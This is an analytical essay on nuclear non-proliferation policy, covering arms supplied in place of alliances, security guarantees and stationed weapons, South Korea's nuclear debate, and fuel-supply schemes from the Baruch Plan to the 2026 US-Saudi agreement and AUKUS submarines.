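The United States kept supplying Taiwan with arms after ending their defence treaty. *To arm or to ally* (Yarhi-Milo, Lanoszka and Cooper, 2016) explains why a patron may prefer to support a client this way. A firm alliance risks entrapment, in which the client drags the patron into an unwanted war. A vague promise leaves the client afraid that the patron will not defend it. Arms help the client defend itself without committing the patron to fight, but some risk remains because the enemy may hold the patron responsible if the client uses them to attack.

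Arms and treaties also work differently as signals. A patron that supplies arms gives up money or weapons at the outset, and it can increase or reduce the flow from year to year. With a treaty, it gives up little until it must either fight or damage its reputation by breaking its promise. According to Yarhi-Milo and her co-authors, arms transfers signal more commitment when they are large, when they include offensive weapons and when the patron has bound itself to regular deliveries.

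In their theory, the kind of support a client gets depends on how far the patron thinks the two states' security interests coincide, and on whether the client's own forces could deter its main enemy and win if deterrence failed. Common interests make a patron more willing to accept the risks of a treaty, while a weak client needs more help of some kind. Taiwan fits reasonably well. Once the United States wanted good relations with China, it shared fewer interests with Taiwan, but the island remained exposed, so arms replaced the promise to fight. Military aid can go mainly to states outside a patron's alliances. In 2015, the United States' thirty-two treaty allies received only 2 per cent of American foreign military financing, while Israel, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan and Iraq, none of them a treaty ally, received over 90 per cent.

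This theory concerns the patron's reasons for supplying arms, which may not match the client's needs. A patron that shares the client's interests only temporarily will supply generously while it does, and the client will know that this won't last. Advanced arms may also give the client technology that makes it less dependent, which, as Yarhi-Milo and colleagues note, would deprive the patron of leverage. Both problems arose in Pakistan.

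### Pakistan: fighter aircraft in place of a bomb

The clearest attempt to substitute conventional arms for a nuclear weapon was in Pakistan, whose government had invited it. In 1974 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that a Pakistan satisfied with its conventional armaments would not risk its economic future on a nuclear programme (quoted as an epigraph in Debs and Monteiro 2016, *Nuclear Politics*). But he had started a nuclear weapons programme two years earlier. He may have meant what he said about the economic burden, though he was also bargaining for the end of an American arms embargo in force since Pakistan's 1965 war with India.

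Henry Kissinger tested the idea in 1976 by offering 110 attack aircraft if Bhutto gave up a reprocessing plant that Pakistan was buying from France. Bhutto did not accept, and the Carter administration withdrew the aircraft the next year. France backed out of the plant in 1978. By then Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who had taken centrifuge designs from his employer in the Netherlands, was leading a separate effort to enrich uranium at Kahuta, near Islamabad. The American offer would not have stopped the enrichment effort, which was more promising than the reprocessing plant and less well known to Washington.

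| Date | American supply | State of Pakistan's enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | Carter cuts off most aid | Test centrifuges have worked, and the main plant is under construction |
| 1981 | Reagan agrees to $3.2 billion over six years and sells 40 F-16 fighters | The Kahuta plant is starting to operate |
| August 1985 | Congress passes the Pressler Amendment | Pakistan is producing, or about to produce, weapons-grade uranium |
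| October 1990 | George H. W. Bush stops military aid and most other aid | There is enough weapons-grade uranium for several bombs |
| May 1998 | Bill Clinton offers aid and aircraft in return for not testing | Pakistan tests nuclear weapons |

In 1979 the United States cut aid to Pakistan under a law that automatically barred help to countries that imported enrichment equipment without full international inspection. The cut is a weak test of withdrawing supply, because the United States was giving Pakistan little military help at the time. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December changed American priorities. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, dismissed as "peanuts". Reagan offered eight times as much, and Congress suspended the law for Pakistan.

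James Buckley, an under secretary of state, defended the new package as the better non-proliferation policy. He argued that sanctions had not stopped the programme, whereas conventional arms would address the insecurity that made Pakistan want a bomb. The F-16s began to arrive in 1983, the same year Pakistan carried out its first "cold test", which sets off a bomb's conventional explosives without a nuclear reaction. In 1984 Reagan wrote to Zia asking him not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent. Pakistan went past that limit, and the aid continued.

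Pakistan had a military reason to accept the aircraft and continue developing the bomb. Forty F-16s improved its chances in a conventional war, but India was several times larger and had exploded a nuclear device. A Pakistani bomb could deter an Indian nuclear attack in a way that no number of F-16s could. Outside analysts also think Pakistan probably later adapted some of the F-16s, which were intended as a substitute for the bomb, to carry nuclear weapons.

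The threat to stop supply was unconvincing as long as the war in Afghanistan lasted, since the United States needed Pakistan to pass weapons to the Afghan resistance. Consistent with the theory of Yarhi-Milo and her co-authors, American arms supplies rose when the two countries' interests coincided and fell when they no longer did, regardless of what the centrifuges at Kahuta were producing. The Pressler Amendment, named after Senator Larry Pressler, was meant to make the threat firmer. It made aid conditional on the president certifying each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. Presidents did so through 1989. Because the first requirement covered only possession, it put pressure on Pakistan not to complete a bomb, but Pakistan could still perfect a design, enrich uranium and make most of the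 parts without clearly breaching it.

Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to make the certification on which aid to Pakistan depended, and the aid stopped. The United States held back 28 further F-16s it had already built and, for years, more than $600 million that Pakistan had paid for aircraft. It is hard to say whether the cut-off hastened the bomb, because Pakistan could probably have assembled one by then. The cut-off did not cause a test, and Pakistan did not conduct one for almost eight years. Its leaders said that they stopped producing weapons-grade uranium in 1991. But the loss of the aircraft gave Pakistan another reason to look elsewhere for ways to deliver a warhead, and in the 1990s it obtained ballistic missiles or missile technology from China and North Korea.

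India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Clinton offered Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif the withheld aircraft and new aid if Pakistan did not test, but Sharif ordered tests on 28 May. India's restraint seems to have mattered more than American aid in keeping Pakistan from testing, because Pakistan held back for years after the aid ended but tested within three weeks of India. The aid may still have delayed a test during the 1980s.

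### Comparisons across many countries

American protection has not kept allies from considering the bomb. Lanoszka counts about thirty states that have at least considered acquiring one since 1945, and over half of them were aligned with the United States. Five of fourteen NATO allies had done so by the 1970s, compared with one of the seven members of the Warsaw Pact. But protection may still persuade an ally to give up the bomb after considering it, so a useful comparison has to follow states over time and distinguish the stages of a programme.

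Bleek and Lorber used this approach on a large number of states, distinguishing those that explored, pursued and acquired nuclear weapons (Gartzke and Kroenig 2014). The reduction they found among states with guarantees is statistically significant, meaning chance alone would seldom produce so large a difference. The guarantee need not have caused it, since guarantors choose whom to protect. Their case study covers South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and the history partly supports them, since interest in a bomb rose when the guarantee looked weaker. But South Korea had a formal treaty all along, so a variable that records only whether a treaty exists would miss this apparent weakening. Alliances also differ in precision and institutional depth, and Narang found less pursuit of nuclear weapons where both were greater.

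Dan Reiter's *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) used statistical tests and case studies to examine alliances, foreign troops and stationed nuclear weapons separately. He found strong evidence that stationed nuclear weapons reduce the motive to proliferate, only very limited evidence that alliances do, and none that troops do. This is almost the reverse of Lanoszka's conclusion. They may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Reiter tested whether states with foreign troops are less inclined to proliferate than states without them, while Lanoszka looked at what happens when an ally suddenly loses troops it had counted on. The abrupt removal of a garrison could cause alarm even if garrisons make little difference to the average state. The United States also put troops and nuclear weapons in many of the same countries, which makes their separate effects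 hard to measure.

The small number of cases is a further reason for caution. About ten of the world's roughly 190 states, or about 5 per cent, have built nuclear weapons. No state appears to have built its first bomb while complete foreign nuclear weapons were on its home territory. If twenty host states each had a 5 per cent chance of building one, and stationed weapons made no difference, there would still be a 36 per cent chance that none of them did. If the hosts were unusually rich and threatened, and each had a 20 per cent chance, that figure would fall to about 1 per cent. The strength of the evidence therefore depends heavily on what one assumes the hosts would have done without the weapons. Studies of earlier stages, such as starting a programme, have more cases, but in those studies South Korea and Taiwan are evidence against the idea that stationed weapons restrain their hosts.

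Host states also had a choice. Reiter argues that a threatened state may refuse stationed weapons because it fears they will drag it into a war. Denmark and Norway, for example, refused to have nuclear weapons on their territory in peacetime. If the governments that accepted the weapons were the ones that trusted Washington most, they might have been less inclined to build a bomb even without them.

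Fuhrmann and Sechser also studied whether stationed weapons deter attack. They compared violent challenges to the hosts of 23 foreign deployments between 1945 and 2000 with challenges to other states, allowing for factors such as geography, political alignment and the target's own nuclear weapons. They report in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* that hosting made a statistically negligible difference to the likelihood of attack. An alliance with a nuclear-armed state, however, was one of the best protections against attack and did more than an ordinary alliance. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, treat the deployments as sunk costs and the public alliance as a way for leaders to tie their own hands. Once bombs are in place, leaders lose little more by leaving them unused in a crisis, but they would lose much more by breaking a public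 promise.

Their finding has its own selection problem. If the United States put weapons where an attack was most likely, host states could look no safer than other states even if the weapons prevented attacks. A weapon with no effect on the enemy could also still matter to the ally, because it takes more to reassure an ally than to deter its enemy.

Stationed weapons might also make proliferation worse by alarming neighbours or weakening the norm against it. In a 2015 chapter, Sechser found little evidence that deployments speed proliferation and thought their overall effect was probably mixed. The Asian cases are consistent with that. China decided to build a bomb in 1955, before American nuclear weapons reached Taiwan or South Korea, though American nuclear threats during the Korean War and the fighting over the Taiwan Strait influenced the decision. North Korea built its main plutonium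 reactor while American weapons were in the South, which is some evidence that stationed weapons can push neighbours to proliferate. But it continued its programme after the weapons left and tested its first bomb fifteen years later, in 2006.

Stationed weapons therefore seem to add little when an ally already trusts the alliance, and the South Korean record suggests that they cannot restore its trust once it has begun to doubt. Reiter's result is the main evidence against this, and it deserves some weight because it directly concerns proliferation.

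### South Korea in 2025 and 2026

South Koreans are again debating whether to build their own nuclear weapons, under a greater threat than Park faced. North Korea now has perhaps 50 nuclear warheads and has tested missiles that could reach American cities, which raises the same doubts about American protection that Europeans had after Sputnik. In a 2025 poll by the Asan Institute, a research organisation in Seoul, about three-quarters of South Koreans favoured building nuclear weapons. Support usually falls considerably when pollsters mention sanctions or the loss of American troops. It is also much lower among the people closest to policy. In a CSIS survey of South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders, published in 2024, 34 per cent were in favour and 53 per cent against.

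Some politicians want the American weapons back. President Yoon Suk-yeol raised the possibility in January 2023 and also said that South Korea could build its own. Several conservatives who sought the presidency in 2025 called for the return of tactical weapons or for sharing on NATO's model, and US Senator Roger Wicker had made a similar proposal in 2024. Returning the bombs would give North Korea fixed targets to strike early in a war, and Fuhrmann and Sechser's evidence suggests they would add little deterrence. Supporters have a stronger argument that the bombs would reassure the South Korean public, but no host government's experience shows how long that reassurance would last if the troops were leaving.

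Washington offered consultation instead. In the Washington Declaration of April 2023, Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT, and President Joe Biden agreed to a Nuclear Consultative Group in which the two countries would discuss nuclear planning. An American ballistic missile submarine visited Busan that July, and in 2024 the governments approved guidelines for combining South Korean conventional forces with American nuclear operations. The exchange resembles the one West Germany accepted in 1966, except that German aircraft were also assigned to carry American bombs. Frühling and O'Neil place both arrangements on a scale of institutional cooperation that runs from consultative bodies in Asia to the effective sharing of warheads in NATO.

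In the CSIS report on friendly proliferation, Chevreuil (2026) describes a "Grand Bargain" under which the United States has long protected South Korea in return for its explicit renunciation of nuclear ambitions. President Lee Jae-myung, elected in June 2025, has kept to the bargain and rejects a South Korean bomb. His officials and the Trump administration continued the consultative group with a meeting in December 2025. But Dalton (2026) includes Seoul among the allied capitals where officials, politicians and analysts are again promoting "friendly" proliferation.

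If Lanoszka is right, the number of American troops will matter more than the consultative group. In December 2025 Congress restricted spending on any reduction below the present 28,500. A month later the Pentagon said in its new defence strategy that South Korea could take primary responsibility for deterring the North, with more limited American support. Hoell calls this general change "burden shifting", as opposed to the older demand that allies share the burden. It puts Lee in a position somewhat like Park's after 1969, except that South Korea now has a large nuclear power industry and one of the world's strongest conventional forces.

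The Trump administration has also become more willing to help with nuclear technology. In autumn 2025 it approved South Korean plans for nuclear-powered submarines and said that it would support a process leading to enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea for peaceful purposes. In 1976 Washington was prepared to risk the alliance to stop South Korea from getting a French reprocessing plant.

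## Reactors and fuel supplied in place of national plants

An enrichment or reprocessing plant can bring a state close to having a bomb, which is why South Korea's interest in such plants has worried US officials for fifty years. The first plan to control these plants dates from 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Under that plan, an international authority would have owned every plant able to produce bomb material and supplied governments with safer materials. Later schemes dropped international ownership but were still based on the expectation that a state with reliable reactors and fuel has little reason to build such plants itself.

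### The Baruch Plan

The plan began as the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), which Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits mainly to Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos laboratory. The report classed uranium mining, uranium enrichment, plutonium production and explosives research as "dangerous." Its "safe" activities included medical isotopes, small research reactors, and power reactors running on "denatured" fuel, which the authority would have mixed with other isotopes to make it useless for bombs. Denaturing works for uranium but has proved much less reliable for plutonium.

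Oppenheimer and his colleagues did not think inspection would be enough. If governments owned enrichment plants, inspectors would have to detect diversion by engineers who knew the plants better than they did. Common ownership would make the rule much simpler, because any nationally owned enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so a government that seized those on its territory would gain no great lead, and the others would have time to respond before it had a bomb.

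Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had appointed US representative on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he argued that terror alone would not stop governments from using the bomb. He kept the proposed authority that would "own and control" everything dangerous (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). His main addition was penalties for states that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block them.

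The Soviet Union objected strongly to losing the veto. Nuremberg.Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account, stresses that the authority would have operated outside the Security Council and decided by majority vote, and that the United States had the majority. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original report, also thought the veto clause was a mistake. If a great power seized the plants, voting rules would hardly settle whether the others went to war.

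The two governments also disagreed about the order of steps. Baruch wanted controls in place before the United States stopped making bombs and gave up those it had. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, called for an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, after which controls could follow, as the American ambassador in Moscow reported in a cable home (Smith, 1946). Under the American order, foreign officials would have surveyed Soviet uranium deposits while the United States still had its bombs, whereas the Soviet order would have required the United States to disarm without knowing what the Soviet Union was building.

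The commission approved the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved it. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, watched the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable. The plan offered research materials and power, but the Soviet government wanted a weapon, and it tested one in August 1949.

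### Atoms for Peace and the NPT bargain

Eisenhower made a more modest proposal in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations on 8 December 1953. The nuclear powers would contribute uranium to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers, so the agency became mainly an inspectorate. The United States had changed its law in 1954 to allow civil nuclear exports, and within a few years it had cooperation agreements with about forty countries. It supplied research reactors, trained foreign scientists and declassified much of the chemistry of reprocessing.

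Atoms for Peace relied on the arrangement that the 1946 report had rejected. Governments would own reactors, and sometimes fuel plants, and inspectors would check that nobody diverted the material. Besides non-proliferation, the United States wanted customers for American industry and a better reputation than the Soviet Union, which soon offered similar help to friendly countries.

The NPT made this exchange general. It bans weapons transfers and requires non-nuclear-weapon states to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting that track nuclear material) on all their peaceful nuclear activities. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Iran reads it as including a right to enrich, while American governments have generally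 denied that such a right exists.

### From a Canadian reactor to an Indian explosion

India used a research reactor given by Canada to make its first nuclear explosive. Canada agreed to supply the 40-megawatt reactor, CIRUS, in the mid-1950s, and the United States provided the heavy water it needed. CIRUS started up near Bombay in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for international inspection.

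CIRUS ran on natural uranium, so India could make fuel for it without an enrichment plant. As the reactor ran, some of the uranium-238 absorbed neutrons and turned into plutonium. Operators could take the fuel out early, before other plutonium isotopes built up and made the material harder to use in a bomb. At a plant in Trombay, finished in 1964, Indian engineers dissolved the used fuel in acid and separated the plutonium. An American company had helped design the plant, which used a process that the United States had declassified.

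A reactor of this kind makes about 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. Running at 40 megawatts for 70 per cent of the time, it would make roughly 9 kilograms a year. The device that India exploded on 18 May 1974 probably contained about 6 kilograms, or eight months' output.

India called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and said it had broken no promise. Canada had warned India in 1971 that it would not accept this interpretation, and it suspended nuclear cooperation within days of the test. The main supplier states began meeting in London in 1975 and later agreed to show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

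India became interested in a bomb mainly because of China and prestige, not because of Canada's reactor. But the reactor saved India several years. Indian engineers later built a larger reactor of the same general type themselves, and it did not start up until 1985.

### The dispute over civil assistance

India's case suggests that supplied equipment helps a state that already wants a bomb. In 2009, two political scientists gave different answers to the statistical question of whether such help generally leads to more weapons. In *Importing the Bomb*, Matthew Kroenig looked only at "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with weapon design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or help in building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He followed states year by year over the second half of the twentieth century, controlling for factors such as wealth, industrial capacity and rivalry with other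 states, and found that those that had received sensitive assistance were significantly more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. The main examples are Soviet help to China, French help to Israel and Chinese help to Pakistan.

Fuhrmann found that ordinary civil agreements also raise the risk, including those covering research reactors, training and materials as well as power stations. He argues that civil help lowers the expected cost of a bomb and makes leaders more confident that their scientists can build one. In a published exchange with Fuhrmann the next year, Kroenig maintained that the danger came from sensitive transfers. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found some support for both men, since countries that received IAEA technical help related to the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue weapons.

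*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that states operating or building power reactors were not significantly more likely to pursue or acquire nuclear weapons than states without such programmes. Miller argues that power reactors add to a state's technical ability but also attract scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and give the state more to lose from sanctions. The order of events supports him, since only two of the ten states that have built nuclear weapons, India and Pakistan, already had a civil nuclear power station when they built their first weapon.

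Fuhrmann and Miller may both be right, because they measured different things. Research reactors and training programmes supplied in the 1950s came with few inspections and created little dependence on the supplier. A power station needs regular deliveries of fuel and parts for decades, and a supplier can stop them.

A different weakness of Kroenig's result is that suppliers mostly gave sensitive help to states already trying to build a bomb. It therefore makes sense to compare recipients with other states that were trying. The table gives a rough count of both groups, excluding the United States and the Soviet Union and using Kroenig's list of recipients.

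| States that worked on a bomb | Built one | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| With sensitive assistance | China, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan | Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Libya, Taiwan |
| Without it | Britain, France, India, South Africa | Argentina, South Korea, Sweden, Yugoslavia |

Four of the nine recipients succeeded, compared with four of the eight others. Unlike Kroenig's analysis, this comparison does not adjust for wealth, and Britain and France needed help much less than Pakistan did. But with so few cases, one doubtful classification matters. North Korea, for example, received Pakistani centrifuges, but the plutonium for its first bomb came from its own reactor and reprocessing plant. Libya bought centrifuges and a weapon design from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network and never built a working enrichment plant with them. Alexander Montgomery argues in *Stop Helping Me* that assistance often fails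 to speed programmes up and sometimes slows them down, because recipients struggle to absorb equipment they did not develop.

Sensitive nuclear help seems to matter most to a poor but competent state that has already decided to build a bomb. There is only weak evidence that ordinary nuclear power stations make states want one.

### Fuel without the fuel plant

Supplying enriched uranium is much less dangerous than supplying the plant that makes it, although the fuel itself is surprisingly close to bomb material. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Reaching 5 per cent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, means removing about 860 of the other atoms. Going on to 20 per cent means removing about 105 more, and reaching the 90 per cent usual for weapons takes only about 27 more after that. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units. If the waste still contains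 0.3 per cent uranium-235, the shares are as follows:

| Uranium-235 content | Share of the work for 90 per cent already done |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | about 78 per cent |
| 20 per cent | about 92 per cent |
| 60 per cent | about 98 per cent |

A state that imports reactor fuel would need its own enrichment plant to enrich it to weapons grade. A plant large enough to supply one big power reactor could instead make material for about twenty simple bombs a year. The importer's used fuel does contain plutonium, but the state would need a reprocessing plant to extract it, and the supplier can agree to take the fuel back.

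Russia has such an agreement with Iran for the power station at Bushehr. Under a 2005 contract, Russia supplies the fuel and has the right to take it back after use. The first fuel arrived in late 2007, and the station joined the grid in 2011. The arrangement limits Iran's access to plutonium, but Iran continued enriching uranium at Natanz, a site Iranian exiles had exposed in 2002. Iran said it could not depend on one foreign supplier, but Natanz was far too small to fuel Bushehr, which weakens that argument.

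The United Arab Emirates went further than Iran by giving up enrichment and reprocessing altogether in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States. South Korea then built it four reactors, which run on imported fuel and provide about a quarter of its electricity. This is the best example of supply in place of national plants, but the Emirates had no enrichment programme to abandon and wanted reactors quickly. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *U.S.‑Saudi Nuclear Deal Invites Proliferation Risks … Unless Safeguards Are Written In* (2026), the Emirates may renegotiate if another state in the region obtains more favourable terms from the United States.

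The IAEA keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at a plant in Kazakhstan to reassure countries that fear their fuel supply could be cut off for political reasons. This is about enough for one large reactor's first load of fuel. The investor Warren Buffett gave $50 million towards the fuel bank, and governments including the United States and the United Arab Emirates gave about $100 million more. The bank opened in 2017 and received its uranium two years later. A country does not have to renounce enrichment to buy from it, but must have lost its normal supply, be unable to find another on the market and be in good standing with the inspectors.

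No country is known to have bought from the bank, partly because commercial suppliers have served civil customers reliably for decades. The bank also stores uranium as a chemical compound that a manufacturer must turn into fuel assemblies, and only a few companies can make them for a given reactor. The bank may reassure a country that only wants electricity, but it is of no use to one that wants the option of building a bomb.

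### When suppliers changed the terms

The worry about cut-offs goes back to the 1970s. In July 1974 the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts for enriched uranium because its plants were fully booked. The decision was unrelated to India's nuclear test two months earlier. At the time, the United States supplied almost the whole non-communist market, so the decision left foreign power companies unsure of their fuel. Brazil was among the countries affected. In June 1975 it ordered reactors from West Germany together with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and by the end of the decade its navy was also secretly developing centrifuges. Brazil's military governments wanted technological independence anyway, but the American decision gave them a good argument for it.

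India had a firmer promise of fuel for its power station at Tarapur. In a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to supply enriched uranium for the station's two American-built reactors for thirty years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then made new exports conditional on international inspection of all of a customer's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. India refused, and pointed out that Congress had changed the terms after the sale. In 1980 the American licensing body rejected further shipments, but President Carter overruled it, and the Senate allowed the exports by 48 votes to 46. France took over the supply in 1982, with American agreement.

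The American pressure led to no new inspections. India already preferred heavy-water power reactors, which need no enriched fuel, and now had another reason to build them. The dispute also weakened the case for relying on foreign supply, since other governments could see that a domestic American law might override a long-term contract. Fuhrmann and Miller both examine how a supplier's help affects the recipient, and Tarapur shows that a supplier can also lose its influence by changing the conditions.

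Iranian officials most often cite Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company. In the mid-1970s the Shah's government lent $1 billion for its plant in southern France and acquired an indirect 10 per cent stake, which entitled Iran to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution Iran cancelled its purchases and asked for its money back. When it later wanted uranium, France refused to supply it. The two countries settled the financial dispute in 1991, and Iran never received any uranium from the plant.

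Iran owned part of an enrichment plant in another country and got nothing from it. This is weaker evidence that foreign supply is unreliable than Iran suggests, because Iran cancelled first. But it has a lasting effect on proposals for shared plants, because Iran's negotiators can reasonably ask what a second share would be worth.

### Iran and the shared plant

Negotiators have returned to the idea of shared ownership several times since Natanz became public knowledge. In 2005 Russia offered Iran a joint enrichment company on Russian soil, while Iran offered foreign companies a part in its own plant. A plant in Russia would make Iran depend on Russian goodwill. Foreign partners in an Iranian plant could observe the work and make cheating more embarrassing, but Iran could expel them and keep the machines.

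In 2009 the two sides tried to agree on a simpler exchange to fuel a research reactor in Tehran that the United States had supplied. Iran would send abroad 1,200 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, most of its stock, and receive finished fuel made from uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent. The two sides disagreed over the order of the steps, as Baruch and Gromyko had. Iran wanted to keep its uranium until the fuel arrived, and the other governments wanted the uranium out of the country first. Iran began enriching to 20 per cent itself in February 2010. The 2015 nuclear agreement instead let Iran enrich to 3.67 per cent in its own plants under close inspection. Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018.

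The idea of a regional consortium came up again in the spring of 2025, when press reports described an American proposal for Iran and neighbouring states to share an enrichment plant. Iran insisted that any such plant be on its own territory. Israel attacked Iran in June, and American aircraft bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. Israel National News' *Iran may resume nuclear negotiations* reports that further American and Israeli strikes followed in February 2026 and that a ceasefire reached that June collapsed. It also cites an IAEA estimate that Iran had about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium in June 2025, and reports that senior figures in Tehran are discussing withdrawal from the NPT.

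By the autumn of 2026 the talks were mainly about that stock. Business Standard's *US-Iran draft proposes uranium transfer, reopening Hormuz within 7 days* described a draft that would have sent it to a third country or diluted it, perhaps with China as guarantor. On 2 November Iran's foreign ministry said no transfer abroad was under consideration (JNS, *Iran*). Three days later, Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026) quoted an Iranian official saying Tehran would discuss its new proposal only after Washington had met seven demands.

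*Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss, 2026) relays a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya, based on anonymous sources, that Washington had accepted Iranian enrichment to 3.67 per cent on Iranian soil, with Iran diluting its more highly enriched stock. *Пробив*, a late-November report in the Bulgarian newspaper Standart, found no confirmed American agreement even to Iran's plan for starting the negotiations. If the reported terms are accurate, the talks have moved away from a consortium and back towards the 2015 arrangement of a small national programme under inspection.

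### An American-run plant in Saudi Arabia

In July 2026, while the United States was fighting to stop enrichment in Iran, it signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Saudi Arabia under which it will consider enrichment there. The Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents the agreement as the basis for a decades-long partnership. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the agreement, the two countries will first conduct a two-year joint study of enrichment in the kingdom. If both governments then agree in writing, enrichment could start at up to 5 per cent and, after another study, rise to 20 per cent. The United States has never transferred enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state.

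American officials have reportedly discussed a "black box", a plant that American companies would build and run without letting Saudis see how the centrifuges work. The agreement rules out sharing centrifuge designs. But *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that, if the study advises against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years. That would weaken the American bargaining position in the study, since a refusal might only postpone a Saudi plant and leave it outside American control.

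A black box protects knowledge fairly well, though not perfectly, as Khan's theft of centrifuge designs showed. The greater danger is that the plant will be seized. An enrichment plant large enough to fuel one power reactor could in theory make enough material for a bomb in two or three weeks. In practice, the new owners would first have to rearrange the machines and run them without the experienced operators, who might disable them before leaving. Still, Oppenheimer's committee had counted on a long delay between the seizure of a plant and a finished weapon, and modern centrifuges could make that delay much shorter.

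The inspection terms are looser than the United States has usually wanted. Since 1997 it has encouraged states to adopt the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors follow up suspicions at undeclared sites. Saudi Arabia refused, and accepted short-notice inspections only at sites involved in the American cooperation. The Arms Control Association points out that such inspections guard mainly against the diversion of material from known plants, whereas the Additional Protocol was a response to secret work in Iraq and North Korea. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that his country would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. The Washington Post, as carried by Ynet in *US intelligence warns Saudi Arabia has not ruled out nuclear weapons*, reported that Saudi Arabia has not ruled out a weapons programme, according to classified American intelligence sent to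 Congress.

Supporters reply that Saudi Arabia would otherwise buy from Russia or China. Jennifer Gordon makes this case in the Atlantic Council's *What to know about the new US-Saudi nuclear deal*, arguing that American involvement preserves American influence over the programme. In the same article, Kroenig supports closer relations but thinks allowing enrichment would be a mistake, and he hopes the study will recommend imported fuel. The point about rival suppliers is convincing for reactors, since Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies all want the order. It is much less convincing for enrichment, because neither Russia nor China has given Saudi Arabia the technology, and Russia makes money by selling fuel for the life of its reactors.

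The agreement could affect two neighbours. The Emirates may ask for the same terms, and Senator Chris Murphy has warned that the deal could push Iran closer to a weapon. Iran's programme is decades older than the agreement, so the agreement can hardly have caused Iranian enrichment. But it does make it harder to tell Tehran that no country in the region needs its own plant.

Trump added to the uncertainty the day after the signing was complete, when he wrote that the deal depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states have recognised Israel. He also wrote in the post that there would be "no enrichment of material", and Hindustan Times' *A pact, then a spanner* notes that it was unclear whether he meant all enrichment or only weapons-grade enrichment. The text sent to Congress in August contains neither condition. By early December 2026, AGSI's *Congress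 and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the deal would enter into force within the month, though the Democrats, who won both chambers in November, could make it difficult to carry out.

### Submarine reactors

Under the 2021 AUKUS pact, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines. They plan to deliver the reactors as complete, sealed units, welded shut, with enough fuel for the life of the vessel. Australia has promised not to enrich uranium, reprocess used fuel or make reactor fuel for this programme. It will own and command the submarines, which will carry only conventional weapons.

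The fuel raises a proliferation concern because American and British naval reactors use weapons-grade uranium. To extract it, Australia would have to cut open a submarine and process the fuel in plants it does not have, and its partners would quickly notice that a submarine was missing. The precedent is a more serious concern. NPT members may withdraw nuclear material from normal safeguards while it powers a submarine, under an arrangement with the IAEA, and no country had used this provision before. Australia is unlikely to abuse it, but a later applicant with its own enrichment plant could use it to keep bomb material away from inspectors.

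South Korea is already citing the precedent. In November 2026 it approved a programme that will start in 2027 and is due to put its first nuclear-powered submarine into service in the late 2030s. The submarine will be about 8,000 tons, and the government estimates the programme will cost 28.9 trillion won (about $21 billion), according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea fast-tracks nuclear submarine project*. South Korean officials want a separate military nuclear agreement with Washington like Australia's, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (2026).

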